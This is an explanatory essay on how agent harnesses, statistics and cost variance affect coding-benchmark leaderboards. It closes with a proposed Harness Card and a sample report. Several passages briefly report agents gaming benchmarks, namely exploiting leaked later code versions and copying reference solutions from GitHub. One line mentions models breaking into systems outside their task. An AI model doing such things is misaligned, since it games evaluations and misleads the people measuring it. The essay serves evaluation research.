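In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, running each combination once. The tasks cover various kinds of office and technical work, including software engineering, and agents get partial credit for finishing part of a task. Some models' ranks change a lot between harnesses. Kimi-K3 ranks ninth in Claude Code, with a score of 60.0, and third in OpenCode, with 69.5. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first in every harness except Nanobot, where GLM-5.3-Flash scores 0.7 points higher.

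Ten models and seven harnesses give 945 ways to compare two models across two harnesses. In the published scores, the models' order reverses in 238 of these comparisons, or 25%. Most of the reversals involve very small leads, and only 17 have leads of at least three points in both harnesses.

Some reversals are larger when only fully completed tasks are counted, which is closer to how coding benchmarks score. In OpenCode, GLM-5.3 completed 35.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.0%. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.3 completed 26.6% and Sol completed 31.0%. By average score, however, Sol leads in both harnesses.

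Yao and colleagues also tested whether a good match between model and harness carries over to new tasks. They used some of the tasks to pick the best harness for each model, then tried those choices on the rest. Compared with using one good harness for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points. Some of the matches therefore seem to give a real but small advantage in completing tasks.

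### Why the results disagree

The table shows the reversals in the five studies that ran at least two models in the same two harnesses and published enough scores to count them. The fifth is imec's test of Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, in which Qwen solved one more task than GLM in Claude Code but fewer in Codex and Pi. The last column counts only reversals in which each model's lead is at least three points. Anthropic advises scepticism about smaller leads when set-ups don't match.

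| Study | Models × harnesses | Comparisons | Reversals | Both leads at least 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| imec | 2 × 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| CORE-Bench | 4 × 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 × 7 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 945 | 238 | 17 |

Three points is a rough cut-off. On CORE-Bench it is less than two tasks, so exceeding it there means little, and some of the smaller reversals on other benchmarks may be real. But the table suggests that much of the disagreement between harnesses comes from how close the models were, since chance or a slight interaction between model and harness is enough to reverse two nearly tied models.

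The largest changes, such as Opus 4.5's 36 points on CORE-Bench, are too large to be noise and are better explained by harness quality. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat CORE-Agent by those 36 points, but it beat Scale's harness by only about four in Joobandi's runs and had almost no advantage over ReAct. The model and Claude Code were the same each time, so the other harness must account for some of the difference. CORE-Agent seems to have been a poor harness for Opus 4.5.

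Other large drops also look like a mismatch between one model and one harness. On *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose, where it kept trying to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models in Goose read the files from the command line instead. The way a harness connects to a benchmark can produce a similar gap. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw solved 71.2% of the tasks when it edited the files directly, but 19.3% when it had to write its patch out as text, because most of those patches couldn't be applied.

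How well a harness suits a model also depends on the kind of task. On the general tasks in *Harness-Bench*, Kimi-K3 scored 65.1 in Codex and 67.3 in OpenClaw, but on 26 tasks involving images and other media, it scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. The results for Opus 4.5 are therefore harder to interpret, because CORE-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and METR's tests differ in their tasks as well as in the harness they compare with Claude Code.

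A harness can also change the order of models by making cheating easier for some than others. Zheng and colleagues found that the containers for many of their tasks still held later versions of the code, including the correct fix. When they removed those versions and reran eight models in OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2. Each model ran once per setting, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. SWE-agent hides these later versions when it lists files, but according to Morph, mini-SWE-agent did not, and a user who tested it with Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks in March 2026 found that the agent had exploited them in 21% of the tasks. Moving models between those two harnesses could therefore change their order without any change in their programming ability.

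Few of these studies test the strongest current models on coding tasks alone. A comparison by Artificial Analysis could help. *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, from the summer of 2026, ran one model, Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode, but a reversal can only appear with at least two models. The new version has two, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis still listed its results as "Coming soon" in late November.

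Artificial Analysis runs each harness with its default settings or with settings published for GLM-5.3-Flash by the harness's developer or Z.ai, which makes GLM. It uses the same settings for Luna, apart from changes needed to connect to OpenAI. If GLM beats Luna only in the harnesses with settings made for GLM, those settings may explain the reversal.

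## How far a leaderboard can be trusted to rank models

A model can top a leaderboard because it is the best one, because the harness or the tasks happen to suit it, or because it had a lucky run. Unlike a count of rank reversals, generalizability theory can estimate how much each of these contributes to a ranking. It is a statistical method first used to judge how dependable psychological tests are.

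### Splitting up the differences between scores

On a leaderboard that tests every model with several harnesses, a harness that suits some models better than others can bias the ranking, much as an examiner who favours certain students can bias exam results. Adding more tasks won't fix that.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues use this formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models:

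*Reliability = M ÷ (M + MT ÷ t + MH ÷ h + R ÷ (t × h))*

- *M* is the variance between models, meaning how much they differ once we average over tasks and harnesses.
- *MT* is the model–task variance, which is high if different models are good at different tasks.
- *MH* is the model–harness variance, which is high if different models suit different harnesses.
- *R* is the residual variance, which includes luck in a single attempt.
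- *t* and *h* are the numbers of tasks and harnesses.

Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would average over all similar tasks and harnesses. The variances are in log-odds, a scale suited to pass-or-fail results. On this scale, the residual variance is fixed at about 3.29.

Suppose *M* is 1, *MT* is 1, *MH* is 0.5 and *R* is 3.29. The last column below gives the chance of ranking two randomly chosen models correctly, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

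| Tasks | Harnesses | Attempts per model | Reliability | Two models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 | 79% |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.65 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 | 80% |
| 17 | 3 | 51 | 0.78 | 84% |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.83 | 86% |

With one harness, even an unlimited number of tasks makes the ranking only slightly more reliable, because the model–harness variance stays at 0.5. Dividing about the same 50 attempts among three harnesses improves reliability much more.

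The formula assumes that every model runs in the same harnesses, so it has no term for one harness being better than another overall. If each model ran in a different harness, differences in harness quality would also count as error. With a variance of 0.5 between harnesses, reliability with 50 tasks would fall from 0.63 to about 0.48. This extra error affects a leaderboard that runs each model in its native harness if readers use it to rank models.

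### Agents are easier to rank than models

Hardy and colleagues applied this method to nine benchmarks from HAL, the Princeton leaderboard that also tracks cost. The data cover 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. They also calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks agents, where a good match between model and harness counts as part of what the benchmark is measuring. These are six of the nine:

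| Benchmark | Ranking agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Across all nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for agents but only 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability for models would rise by at most about 0.10, with the largest gain on the airline customer-service benchmark.

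SWE-bench Verified Mini is the closest of the nine benchmarks to ordinary bug fixing. In the analysis, models account for 14% of the variance there on average and the model–harness interaction for 13%, so how well a model suits the harness matters almost as much as how good it is. With these shares in the formula, adding a second harness raises reliability from about 0.52 to 0.68, far more than adding tasks could.

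But the Mini estimate rests on very little evidence. The dataset has 24 models and two harnesses but only 26 model-harness combinations, so only two models ran in both harnesses. For the other 22, the data can't show whether a high score reflects a good model or a good match with its harness. HAL's public leaderboard lists two scores for at least five of these models, so the dataset may be missing some runs. The general harness's apparent problem with OpenAI models may also have inflated the estimated interaction between model and harness. If so, fixing that problem would make the ranking more reliable without adding any harnesses.

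The estimates for other benchmarks are uncertain too. Hardy and colleagues calculated how closely the results from two harnesses agree for the same models on the same tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947).

CORE-Bench Hard has the highest reliability, even though moving four Claude models to Claude Code nearly reversed their order on it. Reliability describes the whole set of models, here 34 with a wide range of scores, so a ranking can order most of them correctly and still be badly wrong about which one is best.

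Reliability also falls when the models are close in ability, so a benchmark that ranked last year's models well may do poorly with this year's if those are closer in ability. High reliability doesn't show that a benchmark measures the right thing. A benchmark that consistently rewarded agents for exploiting leaked fixes could rank them very reliably.

For ranking models on agent work in general, using more benchmarks helps more than adding tasks to one. Hardy and colleagues estimate that dividing a fixed number of tasks among all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each would be enough for a reliability of 0.71, at a cost of $8,144 instead of more than $47,000 for the full set. But in random samples of 15 tasks per benchmark, the top model was the same as in the full ranking only 83% of the time. Most of the nine benchmarks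 also involve work other than fixing software, so the combined ranking may not suit someone choosing a coding model.

### Testing whether one entry beats the next

Reliability describes a whole ranking, but readers often want to know whether the first agent is really better than the second. Since both attempted the same tasks, we can compare them using only the tasks that just one of them solved. If the agents are equally good, each should solve about half of those tasks. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be by chance.

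Here are two invented pairs of agents, each tested on 500 tasks. In both pairs, A solves 380 and B solves 372.

| | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 346 | 34 | 26 | 94 | 37% |
| Second pair | 371 | 9 | 1 | 119 | 2% |

A leaderboard would show the same scores for both pairs, with A ahead by 1.6 points. But A's lead could easily be luck when the split is 34 to 26, and probably isn't when it is 9 to 1. At the usual 5% threshold, the test finds a significant difference only for the second pair. Readers can therefore check a leaderboard's ranking only if it publishes results for each task, not just totals.

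SWE-bench does publish them. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used them to analyse 254 submissions across four versions of the benchmark without running any models. They tested each entry in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified against the next one down and could not separate any of the 29 adjacent pairs. The lowest probability was 54.5%, far above the threshold.

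Two adjacent entries on the leaderboard typically had different results on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by only one task. The higher entry would have to solve at least 39 of those 61 tasks, to the other's 22, for its lead to be statistically significant. That is a lead of 17 tasks, or 3.4 points, and the whole top thirty spans only 8.8 points.

The top entries are hard to separate because they mostly solve the same problems. The top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51, which leaves 164 that distinguish any of them. The two leaders each solved 396 tasks, including 378 that both solved and 18 that the other didn't.

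Removing the 336 tasks with identical results would make the gaps look larger, but it wouldn't help separate the entries, because the test already ignores any task on which both agents had the same result. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by rescoring the top thirty on the 209 tasks that distinguish the top twenty. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the test still separated none of the adjacent pairs.

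### How many tasks would be enough?

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a gap 80% of the time. For pass-or-fail results, we can write it as:

*Tasks needed ≈ 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²*

Here *g* is the gap between the two agents' pass rates and *d* is the share of tasks that only one of them solves. For a typical adjacent pair on Verified, *d* is 61 ÷ 500, or 0.122. Detecting a five-point gap then takes about 375 tasks, a three-point gap about 1,060 and a one-point gap about 9,600.

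Failing to separate two entries doesn't show that they are equal. If one agent really were two points better, a 500-task test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Kotawala makes the same distinction and finds unresolved pairs on other leaderboards too, though less often. On MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine adjacent pairs in the top ten fell short of this 80% standard.

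Entries further apart are easier to separate. The top thirty on Verified contain 435 possible pairs, and the test separated 194 of them. Testing so many pairs produces some false positives. After a correction for this, 41 remained. Liu and colleagues suggest publishing tiers instead of exact ranks. Without the correction, their rule gives three:

| Tier | Tasks solved out of 500 | Entries |
|---|---|---|
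| 1 | 382–396 | 8 |
| 2 | 362–378 | 12 |
| 3 | 352–359 | 10 |

With the correction, the entries fall into two tiers, of 19 and 11. The boundaries therefore depend partly on the statistical rule, and two entries in the same tier may still differ in ability.

The method can find differences between entries when the differences are large enough. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and 24 entries scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, it found a difference in 14 of the 23 adjacent pairs.

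This also explains why agents are easy to rank on HAL while the leaders on Verified are hard to separate. Liu and colleagues calculated another measure of reliability, which rises when the same agents tend to do better across tasks. It was 0.994 for all 134 entries on Verified, close to HAL's figures for agents, but 0.475 for the top ten. The full list includes entries that solved as few as two tasks, which are easy to tell from the leaders.

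### What the old submissions show about harnesses

Scores in the same submissions also vary when the model is held constant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in nine harnesses, with between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks solved. That range of 29.8 percentage points is more than three times the spread across the top thirty.

Liu and colleagues also tested for model–harness interactions in nine cases where the same two models had both run in the same two harnesses. In six, the interaction was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In two of those six, the harness that was better with one model was worse with the other. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each harness therefore can't turn these scores into a fair ranking of models.

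But this wasn't a controlled experiment, because teams chose their own models and harnesses, and some put more work into a particular combination than others. Harness versions also differed. Three submissions of the epam-ai-run harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made on different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Some of the apparent differences between harnesses may therefore come from different versions or from the effort each team made. Only 61 of the 134 entries on Verified had a single usable model label, so the analysis left out the rest.

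The audited submissions date from 2023 to 2025, so they are better evidence about how to read a crowded leaderboard than about how current models compare. OpenAI has since concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer meaningfully measures software development ability, because of design flaws and contamination.

### Running the same agent again

The paired tests treat each published result as fixed, but running the same agent again would change some of them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this by running three models in two harnesses on all 500 Verified tasks. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. These reruns produced the spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points that *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites.

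Results still varied with the temperature set to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness. In one case, two attempts by Qwen3-32B at a Django task began with the same 93 tokens. The first then continued with a plan to "search" for a class, and the second with a plan to "check" the source code. The model ran different commands in each attempt, and only the second solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine full runs of each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. These figures account only for random variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. Repeating the runs can show which agent is better on those tasks, but the other agent might still do better on different tasks or with a different harness.

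### Uncertainty in time and cost

Leaderboards often print cost to the cent and time to the second without showing how much either varies between runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models attempted every SWE-bench Verified task four times in OpenHands. On average, a model's most expensive attempt at a task cost about twice as much as its cheapest. In extreme cases, one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another at the same task. Tasks with high average costs also varied most between attempts, so a few of them can cause much of the uncertainty in an agent's total cost.

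Very long attempts can reverse which agent looks cheaper. Suppose agent A normally costs $1 per attempt, but 2% of its attempts get stuck and cost $50. Agent B always costs $1.50. In the long run A averages $1.98, so B is cheaper. But if each agent attempts 100 tasks once, there is a 40% chance that A gets stuck at most once. Its average is then $1.00 or $1.49, and the leaderboard wrongly shows A as cheaper. With three runs of every task, the chance of this mistake falls to about 15%.

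As with running times, the median would hide stuck attempts, which matter even more on long tasks. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), early attempts at SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens, and a few used far more.

An evaluator can show how uncertain a cost difference is by calculating an interval: average each agent's attempts at each task, find the difference between the agents, and then resample the tasks many times. For cost per solved task, each resample needs a new total cost and a new count of solved tasks, because both can change. This method can't account for a rare event that never happened in the test. If none of A's 100 attempts got stuck, its costs would all be $1 and the interval would show no uncertainty.

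*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) measures how much more agents spend when code is rewritten without changing what it does. On SWE-bench Verified, costs rose by 4.5% to 25.4% across eight combinations of model and harness, and the interval for the increase excluded zero in seven of them. Success rates on individual tasks were much less certain. Even when an agent succeeded in all 20 attempts at both versions of a task, the interval for the difference was plus or minus 16 points.

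A leaderboard could also report how much an agent's cost, time and calls vary between attempts at the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. An agent that averages $2 per attempt with a standard deviation of $1 has a ratio of 0.5. They ran each task five times and found that resource use varied a lot, especially on GAIA. They didn't test coding, but a team with a fixed budget per bug would also have reason to want this figure.

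Repeating runs on the same afternoon can give a misleadingly narrow interval for completion time, because heavy server load may slow every attempt by one agent and then ease before the next agent starts. Alternating the agents helps, as does spreading the runs over several days, which Anthropic advises.

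## What to hold fixed and what to disclose

A fair comparison of models needs a different set-up from a fair comparison of products. Four designs cover most of what readers want to know:

| Design | Question | The same for every agent | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked harness | Which model does better in this harness? | Harness, prompt, tools, budgets | Whether the order holds in other harnesses |
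| Crossed | Which model does better across several harnesses? | The set of harnesses, each run with every model | How the models do in harnesses outside the set |
| As sold | Which product should I use? | Tasks and grading | Whether the model or the harness deserves the credit |
| Best effort | How much can this model do? | Tasks, grading, effort spent on tuning | What an ordinary user will get |

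Every design needs the same task versions, verifier and network rules for all agents. During work on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a frontier model with an open network connection copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The benchmark now lets agents contact only the model's server and grades each patch in a fresh container.

### One harness for every model

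Running every model in the same harness is the cheapest way to compare them, because each model needs only one set of runs. Zhou and colleagues ran all their models in mini-SWE-agent with the same prompt, tools and 250-step limit, so that differences in score would mainly reflect the models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* takes the same approach with Terminus-2, another harness that offers only a command line.

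Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), an opinion piece, recommends a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out the best that AI can do. It warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. It also notes briefly that both recommended options involve trade-offs, especially in reproducibility, and take extra engineering work.

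Even when the harness is fixed, the provider and API used to reach the model can affect results. Epoch AI cites a 23-point difference that MiniMax reported between its own API and the standard one on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In Epoch AI's tests, one provider never received the reasoning-effort setting, so an open model performed the same at all three effort levels. Evaluators therefore have to record the provider and the API too.

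A benchmark's standard harness can also change over time. For the original SWE-bench Pro, Scale Labs chose SWE-agent because the alternative it tried, Agentless, had trouble editing several files. Every model got SWE-agent's default prompt and at most 50 turns. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, the top five entries now use mini-SWE-agent and the rest use SWE-agent. Most entries had 250 turns and no cost limit, but some older ones had 50 turns and a cost limit. Claude Opus 4.6 scores six points higher than Opus 4.5 on that leaderboard, but the two ran in different harnesses.

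The same page gives two scores for GPT-5, 23.3% in the text and 41.8% in the table. The lower one probably comes from runs limited to 50 turns and $2. If the settings aren't listed beside each score, a reader could mistake the difference for an improvement in the model.

A minimal harness is attractive mainly because anyone can read all of it and see what it does, but it still affects some models more than others. In a test for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in both. A cost ranking based on mini-SWE-agent alone would therefore penalise Kimi.

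Some models also score higher in their native harness. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests how well agents answer questions about code, GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in mini-SWE-agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 in Claude Code and 30 in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 ranks above Opus whether both run in their native harnesses or both run in mini-SWE-agent. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks above the mini-SWE-agent entry for Opus because Sonnet ran in Claude Code.

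Using one company's native harness for every model can also distort cost comparisons. According to Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, open models in Claude Code get so few cache hits through the provider OpenRouter that they cost far more than in Terminus-2. The extra cost pushes them off the Pareto frontier.

### When the harness does the model's work

A locked harness can also hide differences between models by making the important decisions for them. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to download pages of trade records, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the result. The original harness did all of this itself. Two frontier models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

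The scoring was faulty too. It checked the format of a submission and the agent's own account of its work, not the records, so invented records scored as high as correct ones. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested both problems by running seven models on one task, with each combination of harness and scoring method:

| | Original scoring | Scoring against the correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Harness makes the decisions | All seven models tie | All seven models tie |
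| Model makes the decisions | Scores differ, but wrong records earn credit | Scores range from 0 to 1 |

Correcting the scoring alone changed nothing, because the harness had made all seven submissions identical. Giving the models control made the submissions differ, but under the original scoring, a model whose records were all wrong still received a score of 0.523.

Leaving everything to the model also has a drawback. On the wider set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B scored zero because it submitted empty files, although it had fetched most of the records in another version of the harness. Its score therefore reflects a failure to fill in the files and is weak evidence of how it handles failed requests.

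Coding harnesses leave much more to the model, so such an exact tie is unlikely. The harness experiment also covers only one benchmark, which the researchers built themselves. They separately compared four harnesses on τ-bench, where a model's score differed by up to 0.267 between harnesses and the ranking of the models changed. With 15 tasks per combination of model and harness, those differences could be due to chance.

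### Crossing models with harnesses

A crossed design runs every model in every harness. It can show whether the models rank in the same order in each harness, and, as the reliability estimates showed, adding harnesses can make a model ranking more reliable than adding tasks does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* sets a minimum of two models and two harnesses. The tasks, their order, the environment, the grading, the model settings and the stopping rules stay the same. The harnesses must differ in something likely to matter, such as how they compress history or report errors.

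Testing two models in two harnesses can reveal a large mismatch between model and harness, but not a small one. Suppose changing the harness alters the result on 12% of tasks, which is about the share on which neighbouring entries on SWE-bench Verified differ. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% interval for the model–harness interaction is about plus or minus 10 points. With 500 tasks, it is still more than 4 points either way.

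The main disadvantage is cost, since testing three models in three harnesses takes nine sets of runs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran their grid of nine agents on 100 tasks for only $216. But Claude Code runs on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* averaged $2.90 per task, so nine full sets at that price would cost about $16,800.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports 5,778 attempts by three open models, each run in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 97.7% in all three harnesses. Their order reversed in Pi, but by less than a percentage point. Inkling came last in every harness, but its score ranged from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode, a difference far too large to be chance. Using a single harness would still have put Inkling last, but could have misstated its gap to the other models by several points.

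### Red Hat's leaderboard

The software company Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard* tests some models in several harnesses and reports more than the pass rate. These are some of its results on SWE-bench Verified. The FP8 version of Qwen stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

| Model | Harness | Pass rate | Tokens per task (millions) | Cost per solved task | Seconds per task | Error rate |
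|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenCode | 94.0% | 2.45 | $0.06 | 669 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 86.8% | 3.38 | $0.13 | 1,193 | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi | 63.2% | 1.86 | $0.19 | 1,348 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B-FP8 | OpenCode | 93.6% | 2.27 | $0.05 | 706 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B-FP8 | Claude Code | 82.2% | 3.06 | $0.15 | 1,659 | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCode | 83.4% | 1.40 | $0.77 | 343 | 0% |
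| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 86.8% | 1.59 | $0.91 | 319 | 0% |

The FP8 model beats Opus by 10.2 points in OpenCode but loses by 4.6 in Claude Code. Execution errors may explain the loss. Opus leads by 23 tasks in Claude Code, but about 73 of the FP8 model's attempts there had execution errors. If a third of those would otherwise have succeeded, the lead would disappear. The standard version of Qwen, which had far fewer errors, ties with Opus.

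The leaderboard also shows why a crossed design should have no gaps. In the two harnesses where both models have results, the standard Qwen model has an average pass rate of 90.4% and Opus 85.1%. The overall averages put Opus ahead, at 85.1% to 81.3%, because Qwen's includes its poor result in Pi, where Opus has no result.

### Products and upper limits

A benchmark for people choosing a product should test it as sold, with its normal harness, default settings and current version. The Artificial Analysis index does roughly this. Every new release can make the results out of date, and a benchmark can rarely copy ordinary use exactly. For example, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* runs most Claude and GPT models in their native harnesses but turns off web search, which customers can use, because the answers are online.

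A best-effort design suits risk assessments, which METR (2024) argues should measure what a model could do with plausible improvements, since someone might steal the model, retrain it or find better prompts and tools. The design requires generous budgets and a lot of expert work, and its result is a lower limit on the model's ability because a better harness may exist.

The evaluator should choose the harness and settings on separate practice tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports each model at the reasoning effort that scored best, which favours lucky runs. If five settings are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

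Best-effort and as-sold results can differ widely. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a preliminary OpenAI test of how readily its models break into systems outside their assigned task. The models' measured tendency to do so could be over 100 times lower with a production harness and instructions than in the research set-up.

### The Harness Card

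Readers need to know which harness produced the score, whichever design an evaluator uses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven parts. The last column gives their entries for the most elaborate harness in their experiment.

| Part | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, file and network access, time limits for tasks and steps, maximum steps, how the evaluation starts | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
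| Tools | Tool list and descriptions, how the harness selects tools, error format, which errors it retries, whether the model can see each tool | Relevant tools only, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Token limit, ordering, compression, retrieval, lasting memory, caching | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, retrieval of the five most relevant |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, rules for stopping, retrying, escalating, delegating and undoing work | Three tries with growing delays, can go back three checkpoints |
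| Observability | Logs, trajectory format, checkpoints, whether anyone can investigate failures later | Full logs, last ten checkpoints |
| Verification | How the harness reads and checks output, self-checks, tests, detection of loops and other problems, final patch check | Self-checks, full output checks, problem detection |
| Governance | Permissions, allowed and forbidden actions, limits on side effects, handling of passwords, human approval | List of allowed actions |

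Readers need some of these fields, such as compression and caching, to explain surprising results. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues moved Kimi K2.6 from their minimal harness to the improved one, its token use fell by 28% but its cost rose by 25%, probably because compressing the history meant that the provider could reuse less of it from the cache.

The short example is too vague to reproduce, since "structured errors" could mean many things. The longer specification that Zhang, Xu and colleagues publish is more useful because it gives exact thresholds. The card's minimum fields also omit the harness's name and version, which is a serious gap because one update can raise token use by half.

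Gertler and colleagues require disclosure of the harness's name, exact version and paired model. They also want the configuration recorded at the start and end of each run, along with any important changes in between, because some agents can edit their own tools and instructions. Companies may not want to reveal how their harnesses work, so Gertler and colleagues suggest that leaderboards and large buyers could insist on disclosure, and that prompts could stay private as long as authorised checkers can see them.

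Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, also ask for the date of the run, because providers can change the model behind a name, and the container's digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents. None of the eight agent-benchmark papers they audited gave a digest or any cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some judgments were debatable, but whether a paper reports a cost leaves little room for interpretation.

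### Objections to harness-aware evaluation

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that better models will not make the harness unimportant. They say that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, and that optimising a harness still brings double-digit gains. The rise they report from that optimisation, from 69.7% to 77.0%, is double-digit only in relative terms. They also assert that no better model can make up for a harness without good feedback. They designed a stress test of the theory behind this claim but didn't run it, and they didn't measure the recovery rates and delays that the theory depends on.

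The evidence since then is mixed. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the pass rates of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 hardly changed between harnesses, and the choice of model explained about nine times as much of the variation in results as the choice of harness. But the third model, Inkling, was much weaker, which increases the variation explained by the choice of model, and scores near 100% leave little room for a harness to help. Kimi's token use still doubled between harnesses, so costs may depend on the harness even if pass rates stop doing so.

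Another objection is that everyone could use one standard harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a locked harness as a valid design but argue that any standard harness will suit some models better than others. They credit Epoch AI with the same warning, though its article mentions only trade-offs in general. Inkling's results and the large shifts on CORE-Bench support their argument. They also predict that companies will resist a common harness for competitive reasons, which is plausible, but they give no evidence. Even one organisation may also not keep its standard fixed, as the changes to Scale Labs' leaderboard show.

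The third objection is that separating the model from the harness is artificial because users always get them together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree about products but reply that anyone ranking models has to isolate the model's contribution. This follows from what a model ranking is meant to measure, so it needs no experiment. It's less clear that the contribution can be isolated, because a crossed design gives only a model's average over the chosen harnesses. They acknowledge that nobody has a standard way to choose a representative set of harnesses.

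### A sample report

How a benchmark counts timeouts and errors can matter as much as the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* stops agents at about 50 minutes and grades whatever patch exists. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks and still passed 65 of them. Counting timeouts as failures would lower its score from 95% to about 85%. Epoch AI reports DeepSWE results that count timeouts as failures and leave out provider errors.

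Here is a complete report for an invented agent, with the counting rules included:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Design | One agent from a crossed comparison of three models and three harnesses |
| Model | Alder 2, version of 3 November 2026, high reasoning effort |
| Harness | Benchtop 3.4.1, default instructions, full Harness Card published |
| Tools | Command line, file reading, editing and search; no web search or subagents |
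| Context | 200,000-token window; summarises old history at 160,000 |
| Tasks | All 400 tasks in version 1.2; container digests published |
| Budgets | 60 minutes, 200 turns and $10 per attempt; the agent knows the limits |
| Hardware | 8 processor cores and 32 GB of memory per attempt; 20 attempts at once |
| Provider | Alder's developer, through its own interface |
| Dates | 9–13 November 2026, alternating with the other agents |
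| Network and grading | Access to the model's server only; patches graded in a fresh container |
| Attempts | 3 per task, 1,200 in total |
| Pass rate | 62.0% (744 of 1,200); 95% interval 57.7–66.3% |
| Timeouts | 14 attempts, counted as failures |
| Provider errors | 9 further attempts, rerun and left out of all totals |
| Tokens per attempt | 120,000 new input, 2.6 million cached input, 48,000 output |
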